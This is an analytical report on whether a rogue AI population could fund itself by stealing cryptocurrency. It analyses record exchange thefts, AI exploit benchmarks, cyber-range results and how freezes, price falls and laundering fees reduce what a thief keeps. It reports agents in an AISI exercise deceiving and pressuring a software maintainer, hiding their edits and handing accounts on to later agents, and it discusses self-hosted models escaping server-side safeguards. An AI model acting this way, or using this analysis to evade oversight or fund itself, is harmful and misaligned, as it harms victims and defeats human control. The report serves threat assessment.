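The 1,075 losses in Bundi's data had a mean of $8.79 million and a median of $0.5 million. A lognormal curve with that mean and median gives a rough estimate of the odds: about 1 loss in 44 is above $60 million, and 1 in 1,300 is above $1 billion. Thirty thefts drawn at random from this curve would have an even chance of including at least one above $60 million and about a 2% chance of including at least one above $1 billion. Thirty thefts of median size would bring in $15 million.

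The principle holds only for totals that are large compared with what the thief would ordinarily collect. *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables* (2023) shows that some heavy-tailed sums reach moderately high values through many ordinary terms, and only more extreme values through one big jump. For a prolific thief, $60 million is a moderate total, equal to about 270 thefts of the $219,000 median. Reaching $1 billion would take more than 4,500 such thefts, about 22 times as many as TRM counted worldwide in the first half of 2026. A population that survived long enough could reach a low threshold through ordinary thefts, but it would almost certainly need a record theft to reach a threshold in the billions.

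### Whether the pattern would hold for an AI thief

A thief cannot take more than the target holds, but the Pareto distribution has no upper limit. When Bundi simulated bridge losses without a limit, the loss expected in the worst year out of a thousand was 673 times the value of everything in the bridges. Capping each loss at the largest holding of any single bridge reduced that figure to about a third of the total value. The cap matters for small targets. *A Framework for Digital Asset Risks with Insurance Applications* (2024) found that many DeFi services hit by an attack lost everything they had, although larger ones were less likely to. A cap also means that the variance of theft sizes is finite. The argument about one big jump still holds as long as the threshold is well below what the richest targets hold, as $60 million and $240 million clearly are. A population that needed more money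 than any exchange has would have to succeed several times.

The assumption that thefts are independent is harder to defend. One state was behind every theft in the table, so the same skills, contacts and stolen information may have contributed to several of them. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) shows that the principle of a single big jump still holds if the events are only weakly dependent. It fails in the extreme case where two thefts are always the same size, because a huge total then comes from two huge thefts. A rogue AI population might fall somewhere between these cases. If its copies all learned of one flaw in software that many exchanges use, they could rob several exchanges within hours, and the population would still get rich suddenly, though from several large thefts instead of one.

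Rising cryptocurrency prices complicate comparisons between years as well, since the same number of coins counts as a larger theft when prices are higher. This probably matters less than the other problems. Doubling Ronin's value, as if prices had doubled since 2022, changes the Hill estimate only from 1.02 to 0.91. A thief also cares about current dollar value, and the targets of 2026 are richer in those terms.

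The most serious objection is that the record thefts may be better evidence about North Korea than about thieves in general. In the first half of 2026, TRM Labs attributed $643 million of the $972 million stolen to North Korea, nearly all of it from two thefts. Everyone else took $329 million in roughly 200 hacks, or about $1.6 million each. At that average, a population would need about 37 successful thefts to take $60 million, and more to have $60 million left after fees and freezes. Its chance of a billion-dollar theft would also be lower than the 1 in 1,300 from Bundi's data, because those data include some of North Korea's thefts.

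Choosing richer targets raises the average, though less than the headlines suggest. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) puts the mean loss at $95.2 million across 24 thefts from centralized exchanges, but warns that a few very large losses make such means unreliable. If Bybit is in that total, the other 23 averaged about $36 million. Even North Korea rarely steals amounts close to its largest thefts. TRM Labs counts 100 North Korean thefts since 2017 worth $12.8 billion, and the 95 outside the top five averaged about $39 million. CertiK's *Skynet DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, which includes many more small incidents, counts 263 thefts up to early 2026, with an average of about $26 million. All these averages leave out failed attacks, so they overstate what a thief can expect from an attempt.

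## What the record break-ins took, and whether AI agents could do the same

According to public accounts, the Ronin, Bybit and Binance thefts mostly took patience, convincing messages and good software. An AI agent might be able to do that kind of work, though it couldn't copy a theft that took bribed insiders or burglars in an office. The record thefts may therefore be evidence about what AI agents could steal, as well as about North Korea.

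### Three break-ins

Ronin was a bridge that the company Sky Mavis built for its online game, Axie Infinity. The bridge paid out a withdrawal once enough of the computers called validators had signed it. According to press accounts, false recruiters approached Sky Mavis staff, and an engineer opened a job offer that carried spyware. Starting from the engineer's computer, the thieves obtained the keys of enough validators to approve withdrawals themselves, and they took the money in March 2022. Sky Mavis found out six days later, after a user tried and failed to withdraw funds.

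Bybit kept the coins it lost in a cold wallet, and several employees had to approve any transfer out of it. The thieves compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, whose software Bybit used to manage the wallet, and changed what that software showed to Bybit. In February 2025 Bybit's staff approved what looked like a routine transfer, which gave the thieves control of the wallet. *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), which the FBI published days later, attributed the theft to the North Korean activity the FBI calls TraderTraitor. The FBI also blames North Korean state hackers for the Ronin theft.

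*Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives Binance's detailed timeline of the break-in at the company. In June 2026 an employee on the wallet development team downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the login details, but the incident had exposed who did what on the team. In September another software engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fake company, met its supposed chief executive online and then downloaded malicious code. On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet developers.

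Nine days later they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen login details to start the theft. In four minutes they moved 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of five hot wallets, then took bitcoin and other coins. An internal alert warned Binance, which suspended withdrawals, but some transfers still went through. While the theft continued, staff had to create new procedures for revoking the hackers' permissions. The last transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

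The FBI blamed the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, and North Korea rejects the accusation. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* also blames the group and points to a compromise of the system that signs transfers from Binance's hot wallets.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the victim's AI tool. The poisoned software, the false recruiter, the reused login details and the overly broad permissions were all familiar, and "none of it required a model". Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that many security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. Both can be right, since hackers may use AI for work they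 could do without it. Segal's argument is about what human thieves needed, and doesn't address whether an AI agent could have done the work in their place.

### The skills, and where a face was needed

The three thefts can be broken down into six skills.

| Skill | What it involved | Human voice, face or presence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Finding the few employees or suppliers with a path to the wallets | None |
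| Deceiving people over a long period | A false job offer at Ronin; a tampered tool and sham interviews at Binance | Voice and probably face for the interviews; none for the tool |
| Intrusion | Getting from one compromised computer to the systems that control the money | None |
| Understanding the signing process | Knowing whose approval the wallet needed, and what the approvers would see | None |
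| Timing | Holding access at Binance for nine days without giving it away | None |
| Moving the funds | Emptying wallets within minutes, before staff could react | None |

As far as public accounts show, no thief had to be physically present anywhere. Interviews needed a voice and probably a face, but thieves also got in by other means. The attack on the first Binance employee used a tampered tool and required no conversation. Convincing live video would give an AI thief more options, but it isn't essential.

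These accounts may understate how much human work the break-ins took, because a victim can reconstruct what happened on its own systems much more easily than it can find out how many people worked behind a fake company, or for how long.

### Stealing through flaws in code

AI agents have one way to steal a large sum without deceiving anyone, which is to exploit a mistake in a smart contract. Such a mistake sometimes lets a thief make the program pay out other people's money. In November 2025 someone used a rounding error to take more than $120 million from Balancer, a trading service. The reported value was twice the price of the $60 million chip order.

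Xiao, Killian and colleagues describe the Balancer case in a study Anthropic published in December 2025. They built a test called SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, they made a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at the time and gave an agent an hour to find a flaw and write a program that profited from it. Together, ten models exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550 million in simulated money.

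The models may have read about many of those thefts during training. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded with 13 of 20 contracts that were robbed after its training data ended, and took $3.7 million. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 included, the total was $4.6 million. A year earlier the figure for recent contracts had been $5,000, and the researchers describe the rise as a doubling every 1.3 months. Two contracts supplied 92% of the money, which weakens the evidence for this trend. The test was also easier than a real theft, because each model had eight attempts at a contract and each agent started with a million units of the blockchain's own coin, worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more at 2025 prices. A real thief would have to borrow its starting money, although some blockchain services lend large sums for the length of a single transaction.

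Contracts with no known flaws produced far less. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each examined 2,849 recent ones, and both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in all. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218. At that rate, stealing $60 million would take more than 32,000 flaws and a search through about 46 million contracts, nearly five times as many as people deployed on that blockchain in six months. Many of these targets were probably small, since the researchers accepted any token with at least $1,000 available for trading. Across the benchmark, revenue depended mainly on how much money a contract held and had no meaningful link to how complex its code was. A thief who wants $60 million therefore needs a flaw in a contract that holds a lot of money, and scanning thousands of small contracts does not help much.

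In February 2026 OpenAI, the crypto investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released another test, EVMbench, built on 120 flaws that human auditors had found in 40 projects. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, report that the best agent in the original study detected 45.6% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. They tested five agents on 22 real thefts that happened after the models' release. Each agent had six hours per theft and had to finish with a profit. None of the 110 attempts succeeded, although in a separate detection test the best agent identified the flaw in 13 of 20 cases. The agents spent most of their time reading code. They often lacked information about the other contracts the target relied on, stopped after failed transactions, or could not combine the necessary steps in the right order.

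That result dates from March 2026, and later models did better on a test with more help. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents repeat 200 past thefts on copies of the blockchains involved. An agent running GPT-5.5 took 43.7% of the original thief's profit in the average case and $57.4 million in total. It cost $2.39 per case to run, or less than $500 for the whole set. But the older thefts could have been in the models' training data, and the researchers told the agents which function contained the flaw and what type of flaw it was. In EVMbench, such hints raised one agent's exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7%.

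These tests provide little evidence about whether AI agents could carry out break-ins like those at Ronin, Bybit and Binance. Xiao and colleagues left out thefts that relied on deceiving people or on stolen private keys because they considered those beyond their agent's abilities.

### Breaking into company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures intrusion more directly, with simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. Because each puzzle tests one skill in isolation, AISI had also built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. By May a newer version was completing it in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The networks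 were small and undefended, and the agent began with access to them, which AISI acknowledged made the ranges easier.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. That record is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. The bigger uncertainty is how the model would do elsewhere, because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start.

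Even so, an agent that can cross a protected company network unaided might well do what the Binance hackers did when they got from one engineer's computer to those of two wallet developers. Its chances would depend heavily on how closely the company monitored its network. Binance detected the June intrusion and says it stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026, but it missed the successful one in October. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that progress in AI changes the calculation of risk for every organization.

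Agents have already got into real systems. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did so during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic methods, such as reusing exposed login details. Even these methods are worrying, since stolen login details also helped thieves get into Binance's wallets.

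### From a five-hour test to a months-long operation

An agent can finish the Zero Energy range in an afternoon. The Binance operation lasted between four and five months, much of which the hackers must have spent waiting for people. They also had to come back after Binance shut them out in June. Success on the range is therefore good evidence that an agent could carry out the intrusion itself, but much weaker evidence that it could manage the rest of an operation like this.

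The closest evidence on whether agents can deceive people comes from an accident. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and gave them open access to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent that had not been told to deceive anyone tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer. After somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

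This agent chose its human targets, kept up a deception and adapted when it met resistance, as the Binance hackers had to. But the maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The unauthorized activity lasted at most four days before security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI describes messages, files and fake profiles, but no voice or video calls. It also warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

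If agents can handle tasks of about a week, as the trend in task length suggests, several agents could carry out a months-long operation as a series of shorter tasks with good notes between them. AISI saw a crude form of this in the same exercise. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used those accounts.

The harder problem for agents is completing every stage of a theft. Suppose there are four: winning somebody's trust, getting from that person's computer to the wallet team's, learning how the company signs transfers, and moving the money before anyone intervenes. Agents that succeed at each stage half the time would complete only 1 operation in 16, while agents that succeed 80% of the time would complete about 2 in 5.

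A rogue AI population could compensate for low odds by running many operations at once. Even if each attempt had only a 1 in 16 chance of success, eleven independent attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one theft. Human thieves also seem to rely on repetition, judging from the 57 threats that Binance says it stopped. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Reuters that Binance was "just getting barraged". But attempts by copies of one model would not be independent. They would probably resemble each other, so an exchange that recognized one could warn the rest of the industry, and many would fail together.

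Of the remaining skills, moving the funds suits software best. People could not have emptied five wallets in four minutes by hand, and the Binance hackers used a script. The agents in SCONE-bench wrote programs that carried out thefts from start to finish, though only against copies of blockchains.

It is less certain that AI agents could exploit an exchange's signing process. An exchange's internal systems are private, so a thief has to learn from the inside how they authorize transfers. Agents read unfamiliar code quickly, but the agents that Peng and colleagues tested often failed because they did not understand how their target interacted with other systems. It is also unclear how well an agent would judge when to act, because a test that rewards finishing the task gives it no reason to wait. The Binance hackers had access to the wallet developers' computers for nine days before acting,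 and could have lost it at any moment.

The hijacking of Binance's AI tool might help an AI thief more than it helped the human ones. An AI assistant with broad permissions has an insider's access, and an attacker may be able to mislead it through text alone, without a voice or a face. In the AISI incident, an agent also tried to influence other people's AI assistants. If more companies give such tools access to sensitive systems, thieves could have less need to deceive humans.

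On this evidence, a rogue AI population in late 2026 would be more likely to steal through a flaw in code than to repeat the Binance operation. A code theft can be over in hours, doesn't involve any of the victim's employees and costs little to attempt. It would usually bring in much less, though. The median profit in the cases that Huang and colleagues collected was $49,000, although the largest theft took $513 million. One lucrative flaw could be enough to reach a threshold of tens of millions of dollars, but reaching a threshold in the billions would probably require breaking into an exchange.

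### Defenders with the same models

Many exchanges and software developers are using the same AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Both statements could be true if attackers have been adopting AI faster than they have been increasing their total number of attacks. The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organizations that promptly fix known weaknesses would therefore stop much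 of the current AI-driven activity.

For smart contracts, though, the attacker has some advantages. Developers can replace a deployed contract's code only if they designed it to be upgradeable. Of the 541 thefts that Huang and colleagues collected, 388 (72%) involved contracts that weren't upgradeable, so the developers would have had to find the flaw before launch. Where repair was possible, the GPT-5.5 agent produced a working fix in only 23.4% of cases, about half its score for exploitation. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) points out that defenders also need people to check what the AI reports. A thief can skip most of that checking by running the attack on a copy of the blockchain and seeing whether it makes money.

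Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues more generally that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This seems right for a large exchange. An automated defense that wrongly blocks customers' withdrawals or shuts down a wallet does serious damage, while a failed attack usually costs the attacker a few dollars.

Some of the best defenses against a Binance-style theft need no AI. Segal recommends that people run untrusted code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. He also says companies should promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports a suspicious interview, because an employee who was secretly looking for another job has a reason to keep quiet about it. Both measures would work equally well whether the recruiter was a North Korean hacker or an AI agent.

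For the Zero Energy tests, AISI switched off the cyber safeguards used on publicly available models, so an ordinary OpenAI customer could not expect the same results. But safeguards that run on the developer's servers would not constrain a rogue AI population running its own copies of a model, because those copies would not use the servers. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does change the weights themselves, but anyone who holds the weights can weaken the refusals with further training.

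Such a population could most easily use open-weight models, and some of these can already carry out thefts well in tests. In CyberChainBench, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro made 36.6% of the original thief's profit in the average case, at a cost of $0.37. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, scored 37.4% and cost nearly ten times as much. Other open-weight models did far worse, including Kimi K2.6 at 3.6%. The NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

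AISI's published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI models, so they do not show how well open-weight models can break into networks. If the best open-weight models cannot yet match GPT-6 Astra, a rogue population that depends on them would be less likely to get across an exchange's network than AISI's results suggest. That gap would close if a developer published the weights of an equally capable model, or if somebody stole them.

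## How much of the stolen sum the thief keeps

A rogue AI population that carried out a theft as large as Binance's could spend only part of the $6.3 billion. It would lose some to freezing (f in the formula for spendable money), some to bad sale prices and a falling market (m), and some to launderers' fees (d).

### Who can freeze what

A stablecoin runs on a smart contract that records how many tokens each address holds. The issuer can blacklist an address, which makes the contract reject every transfer out of it, even one signed with the right private key. White explains that the issuer can sometimes also destroy the blocked tokens and create replacements for the victim, who then recovers the full amount.

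Bitcoin and ether have no issuer to keep a blacklist. Anyone who wants to stop stolen bitcoin usually has to wait until the thief sends it to an exchange or another company that takes custody of it. That company can usually return the coins as well as block them. Services that never take custody can do less. A bridge, for example, can pause transfers, but the coins then tend to stay in a wallet that only the thief can open, where neither the thief nor the victim can use them.

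The Binance thieves took many kinds of assets, so their haul shows the difference clearly. *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (Novaknown, 2026) gives TRM Labs' count of freezes on the first night.

| Who acted | What they froze | Minutes after the main sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | $971 million in USDT, later about $1.77 billion | 37 |
| Circle | $823 million in USDC | 40 |
| Ripple | $40.5 million in RLUSD | 97 |
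| World Liberty Financial | $27.8 million in USD1 | 106 |
| Arbitrum Security Council | about $30 million in ether and ARB | 224 |

The first four rows are dollar stablecoins. Arbitrum is a network that runs on top of Ethereum, and its Security Council is a committee with emergency powers. The council moved the ether out of the thieves' wallet without their signature, so stolen ether can sometimes be seized. But the council can do this only on Arbitrum, and most of the stolen ether was elsewhere.

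These freezes total about $2.7 billion, or 42% of the $6.36 billion that TRM counts as stolen. Later counts are slightly higher. Varghese, in *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court*, puts the total at about $2.85 billion, or 45% of Binance's figure of $6.3 billion.

After the Bybit theft, companies froze about $43 million, or 3%. Novaknown argues that the response was no worse at Bybit and that the gap comes from what the thieves took. A rough formula helps to check this:

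f ≈ s × q

Let s be the share of the haul held in tokens that their issuer can freeze, and q the share of those tokens that issuers freeze in time. At Binance, at least $733 million in stablecoins escaped the freezes. The thieves sold about $325 million of USDT for ether, and also sold $48 million of RLUSD. They put another $60 million of USDT into the lending service Aave, where they borrowed ether against it, and $300 million into JustLend, a similar service. Issuers froze a further $2.66 billion, so the haul contained about $3.4 billion in stablecoins. That makes s about 53% and q about 78%.

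The Bybit thieves took more than 400,000 ether, White reported at the time, and almost nothing that an issuer could freeze. Since s was close to zero, very little would have been saved even if every stablecoin company had acted instantly. Novaknown's explanation therefore holds up, although speed did matter for the stablecoins at Binance, because every extra minute before a freeze gave the thieves time to swap more of them.

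### Frozen, seized and returned

A stolen coin is frozen when the thief cannot move it, seized when a government controls it, and recovered when it has been returned to the victim. News reports about Binance often confuse these terms, partly because the same money can pass through each stage and appear in several announcements.

On 12 November 2026 the US Justice Department announced that courts had authorized it to "seize or restrain" more than $1.2 billion (quoted in TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers, freezes $1.2bilion*). Restraining an asset means locking it where it is. Stone (2026) points out in *Binance Hack Money* that this sum was part of the $2.7 billion already frozen and that nobody had returned any of it by 16 November.

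A week later, in *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026), the US Department of Justice announced a forfeiture action, which asks a court to transfer ownership of more than $1.1 billion in cryptocurrency to the government. Casiano (2026), in *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto*, identifies the cryptocurrency as USDC. If so, Circle must have frozen more after the first night, when its total was about $825 million. The department also said it had helped with the "freezing, seizing, and/or the return" of over $2.9 billion. That figure combines all three, so it doesn't show how much Binance has recovered.

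According to Varghese, Binance says it has covered the full $6.3 billion for its customers, separately from the recovery effort. White expects Binance to recover nearly all the frozen USDT and USDC, because their issuers can reissue the tokens. Other frozen coins may stay frozen permanently, in which case Binance will lose more than the thieves gain. Money the thieves cannot move is worth nothing to them, whether or not Binance gets it back, so f should include everything frozen.

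### Address lists and court orders

Police and courts can also make the unfrozen coins harder to use. After the Bybit theft, the FBI published a list of Ethereum addresses and asked exchanges, bridges and other services to block transactions involving them. In the US Department of Justice's announcement on the Binance case, an FBI official says the bureau traced stolen assets and shared information with cryptocurrency companies, and a Secret Service official says his investigators identified and froze funds "within minutes of the hack".

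In November, Binance also obtained a court order in the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial zone with its own legal system, to freeze assets worth up to $6.5 billion. Malinga (2026) reports in *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* that the law firm Gibson Dunn called this potentially the largest publicly known order of its kind. The $6.5 billion is a ceiling on what the order covers, not an additional sum that anyone has frozen, so adding it to the $2.85 billion would be a mistake.

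The order requires 18 firms, including Circle and World Liberty Financial, to keep stolen tokens frozen, according to CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court*. It also lets Binance circulate a list of suspect wallet addresses and update it as the thieves create new ones.

The order cannot move any bitcoin, though. *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) describes how Binance has combined the court orders with notices sent through bitcoin transactions. A thief can ignore such a notice, and a rogue AI would have no reputation or passport to lose by doing so. Brokers and exchanges risk more, because a business that accepts coins from a listed wallet will struggle to claim that it didn't know. As a result, it is likely that fewer buyers will accept the coins and that those who do will pay less.

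### Selling a large amount at once

A big sale pushes down the price as it goes along, because the seller uses up the best offers first. Traders estimate this effect, called price impact, with a square-root rule:

price impact ≈ σ × √(Q / V)

Here σ is the asset's daily volatility (how much its price typically moves in a day), Q is the amount sold, and V is the total amount traded in a day. Selling four times as much roughly doubles the price impact.

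TRM found the Binance thieves holding more than 420,000 ether after the theft, worth about $980 million at the time. If, for illustration, ether's price moves 4% on a typical day and $10 billion of it changes hands, selling the whole holding would lower the price by about 1.3%. If the thieves could use only small markets that trade $500 million a day, the price would fall by 5.6%. So a thief with access to large markets can sell even a record haul of ether without losing much to the falling price, as long as nobody blocks the sale.

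The thieves did much worse than this on the night of the theft. They paid $325 million in USDT for about 122,300 ether, or $2,657 each, when ether was trading elsewhere at $2,300–2,350. Chainalysis values that ether at $285 million, which puts the loss at 12%. With the same assumptions about volume and volatility, the square-root rule predicts a loss of about 0.7%.

Haste explains most of the difference. The thieves had to get out of USDT before Tether blocked it, so they bought ether from decentralized exchanges and specialist dealers within about half an hour, at whatever price they could get. Binance's suspension of withdrawals also made it harder for other traders to bring in more ether and close the gap. The thieves got poor prices on other coins too. 华尔街见闻's *“整晚都在和黑客交易”，币安被黑，币圈发财* (2026) reports that they bought about 638 million TRX, the coin of the Tron network, at 36.7 cents when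 the market price was about 33 cents. Their sale of $48 million in RLUSD briefly pushed that stablecoin's price down to 81 cents.

The data company Bitquery estimates that poor execution cost the thieves about $119 million, according to The Straits Times' *Frantic Binance hackers created windfall for crypto traders* (2026). About half of that went to traders and automated trading programs. This one-night loss would have paid for the $60 million chip order almost twice, but it is under 2% of the headline value and far less than the thieves lost to freezing.

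### Falling prices

Over the next five weeks, a general fall in the market cost the thieves much more than their bad trades did. By TRM's count, they held 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin after the theft. The table shows what those coins would have been worth on later dates if the thieves had sold none.

| Date in 2026 | Ether | Bitcoin | Value of the holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October | about $2,325 | about $78,000 | $2.4 billion |
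| 20 November | $1,596 | $58,410 | $1.74 billion |
| Early December | $1,453 | $46,674 | $1.46 billion |

The October bitcoin price is implied by TRM's total. The November prices come from CoinLab, and the December prices come from the ticker on CoinLab's *Dory hack explained*. Ether fell by about 37% and bitcoin by about 40%, so the holding lost 39% of its value, or $940 million, and m is about 0.61 for anything the thieves still held. Ether had just risen by 10%, so the December prices already include a partial recovery.

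Prices can also rise, and a government may be able to wait for a boom. An AI population that needs $60 million within six months has to take whatever price it gets, and to pay the same rent it may have to sell more coins than it planned.

### What launderers charge

Stolen ether is hard to spend once investigators have labeled it. White lists the usual ways to turn such coins into ordinary money: exchanges that barely check identities, "money mules" who can pass the checks, criminal escrow services, over-the-counter brokers, and banks or laundering services in less regulated places. All of these involve people who risk arrest and want a share of the money.

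The Binance theft gives a rough lower bound for that share. According to Novaknown, the specialist dealers who took the thieves' orders for ether kept about $6.7 million, or 2% of the $325 million they handled. But the dealers only exchanged one traceable coin for another. Someone who turns coins known to be stolen into clean dollars takes a bigger risk and can charge more. Taking the 20% from the earlier example of a $1 billion theft as a guess at that higher fee gives a working range of 2–20%.

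A thief can avoid the cost of cashing out by paying suppliers in cryptocurrency. White cites a 2025 report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of governments that tracks sanctions on North Korea. The team found that North Korea had used stablecoins directly in deals for military equipment and raw materials such as copper. But a thief who pays this way has to hold stablecoins again, at least briefly, and the issuer could freeze them.

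### Whether thieves would learn to avoid stablecoins

The 45% frozen at Binance should not be treated as the normal rate, because future thieves can see which coins got away. The Binance thieves evidently knew the risk already. The tracing company Arkham counted $911 million that they swapped into ether and TRX, according to Whale Alert's *Arkham says Binance hack caused $6.01 billion in losses* (2026). Whale Alert's *Binance breach attacker dumps $158M in stolen altcoins into ETH* (2026) reports that they also quickly sold about $158 million in smaller coins for ether. A future thief could go further and choose targets that hold mostly bitcoin and ether, in which case the frozen share can be tiny, as it was at Bybit.

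However, the Binance thieves would have ended up with less if they had left the stablecoins behind. Only about 1% of the remaining haul of about $3 billion would have been frozen, but the thieves would have given up the $733 million in stablecoins that escaped the freezes. Unless taking stablecoins slows the theft down or sets off an alarm, a thief might as well take them, even if some are later frozen.

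Swapping the stablecoins faster would help more, but only up to a point. The thieves lost 12% when they sold $325 million of USDT. Under the square-root rule, selling all $3.4 billion of their stablecoins in the same markets would have lost them about 40%, and those markets may not have held enough ether at any price. But a 40% loss is still better for the thief than having 78% frozen. Software that could swap coins across many markets at once might therefore keep more of the haul than the Binance thieves did. Issuers can also freeze coins much faster than Tether did, which took 37 minutes.

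Thieves also find it hard to avoid stablecoins for long. Those who hold only bitcoin and ether bear the whole risk of a falling market. From late October to early December, falling prices wiped out nearly as large a share of the value of the Binance thieves' coins as freezing had taken from the original haul. A thief who wants a steady budget needs dollars or something pegged to them. Even at Bybit, where the loot was ether, a financial crime unit run by Tether, Tron and TRM Labs froze close to $9 million linked to the theft, according to Digital Money Box's *T3 Financial Crimes Unit Freezes $9 Million Linked to Bybit Hack* (2025). Tether's part in the unit suggests that the thieves had converted some of the ether into USDT.

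### The share that is left

Multiplying the factors gives the share of the headline value that a thief could eventually spend if it launders everything and nobody seizes the coins later.

| Case | Not frozen | Price ratio m | Kept after fees of 2–20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit, if sold near the price at the theft | 97% | 1 | 78–95% |
| Binance, if sold at October prices | 55% | 1 | 44–54% |
| Binance, if held until early December | 55% | 0.61 | 27–33% |
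| Binance, counting only ether and bitcoin, held until early December | 38% | 0.61 | 19–23% |

The last row covers the case where the thieves can never use their other unfrozen assets, which include $296 million in XRP that had not moved in the first two days and the USDT in JustLend. Arkham's early estimate that $2.9 billion was still movable falls between the $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin and the roughly $3.5 billion that nobody had frozen.

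The share a thief keeps ranges from about 19% to 95%, depending mostly on which coins it took and when it sold them. For a theft as large as Binance's, even 19% is $1.2 billion, enough to pay for the $60 million chip order 20 times. The share matters much more for smaller thefts. From $285 million, the headline value of the Drift theft, a thief would keep $54 million at the bottom of the range, not quite enough for that order, and $271 million at the top, enough to run the same chips for a full year.

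## How fast stolen funds have been laundered

After a theft as large as Binance's, a thief might eventually keep $1.2 billion or more. But a rogue AI population that needs $60 million within six months also has to get the money in time. The formula for spendable money accounts for this delay with g(t), the share laundered by time t. Many figures in news reports look like g(t), but most measure an earlier step.

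Laundering has three stages, each timed here from the moment of the theft. Movement is complete when the thief first transfers the coins onward, usually within minutes. Conversion is complete when the thief has swapped them for coins that no issuer can freeze and, in most large thefts, has sent those coins to another blockchain or through a mixer to obscure their origin. That takes days to weeks, and sometimes longer. Cash-out is complete when the thief has ordinary money, or goods and services, which can take months or years after a record theft. A population can pay for computing only once it has cashed out some of its money.

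The word "laundering" can refer to any of these steps. For example, *Binance Hacker Moves $594 Million in Stolen Ether in Two Days* (Faisal, 2026) describes a burst of transfers on 19 and 20 November as laundering that was ramping up. Only part of the ether went through services that swap one coin for another. The rest moved between newly created wallets, which makes investigators' work harder but brings the thieves no closer to spending it.

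### Ronin and Bybit

Sky Mavis did not notice the Ronin theft of 23 March 2022 until 29 March, so at first the thieves had no reason to hurry. They then used Tornado Cash, a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain that takes deposits in fixed amounts so that they all look alike. In *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count $449.1 million from the theft going into the mixer, or 72% of the headline value. This took 1,751 deposits of about $256,000 each. The thieves' withdrawals overlapped in time almost entirely with their deposits, so they had some mixed ether long before they finished mixing.

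Fu and colleagues say the whole Ronin case spanned 601 days, which may be too long. They give 1,081 days for WazirX, an Indian exchange robbed in July 2024, but fewer than 900 days had passed since that theft when their paper came out in December 2026. Their spans must include activity from before the thefts or contain errors. The deposits are a better guide to speed. No case in the study had deposits spread over more than 329 days, so the Ronin thieves must have deposited an average of at least $41 million a month. Investigators later recovered a small part of the money. The researchers followed coins only until they reached an exchange or a similar service, so the study doesn't show when the thieves got cash.

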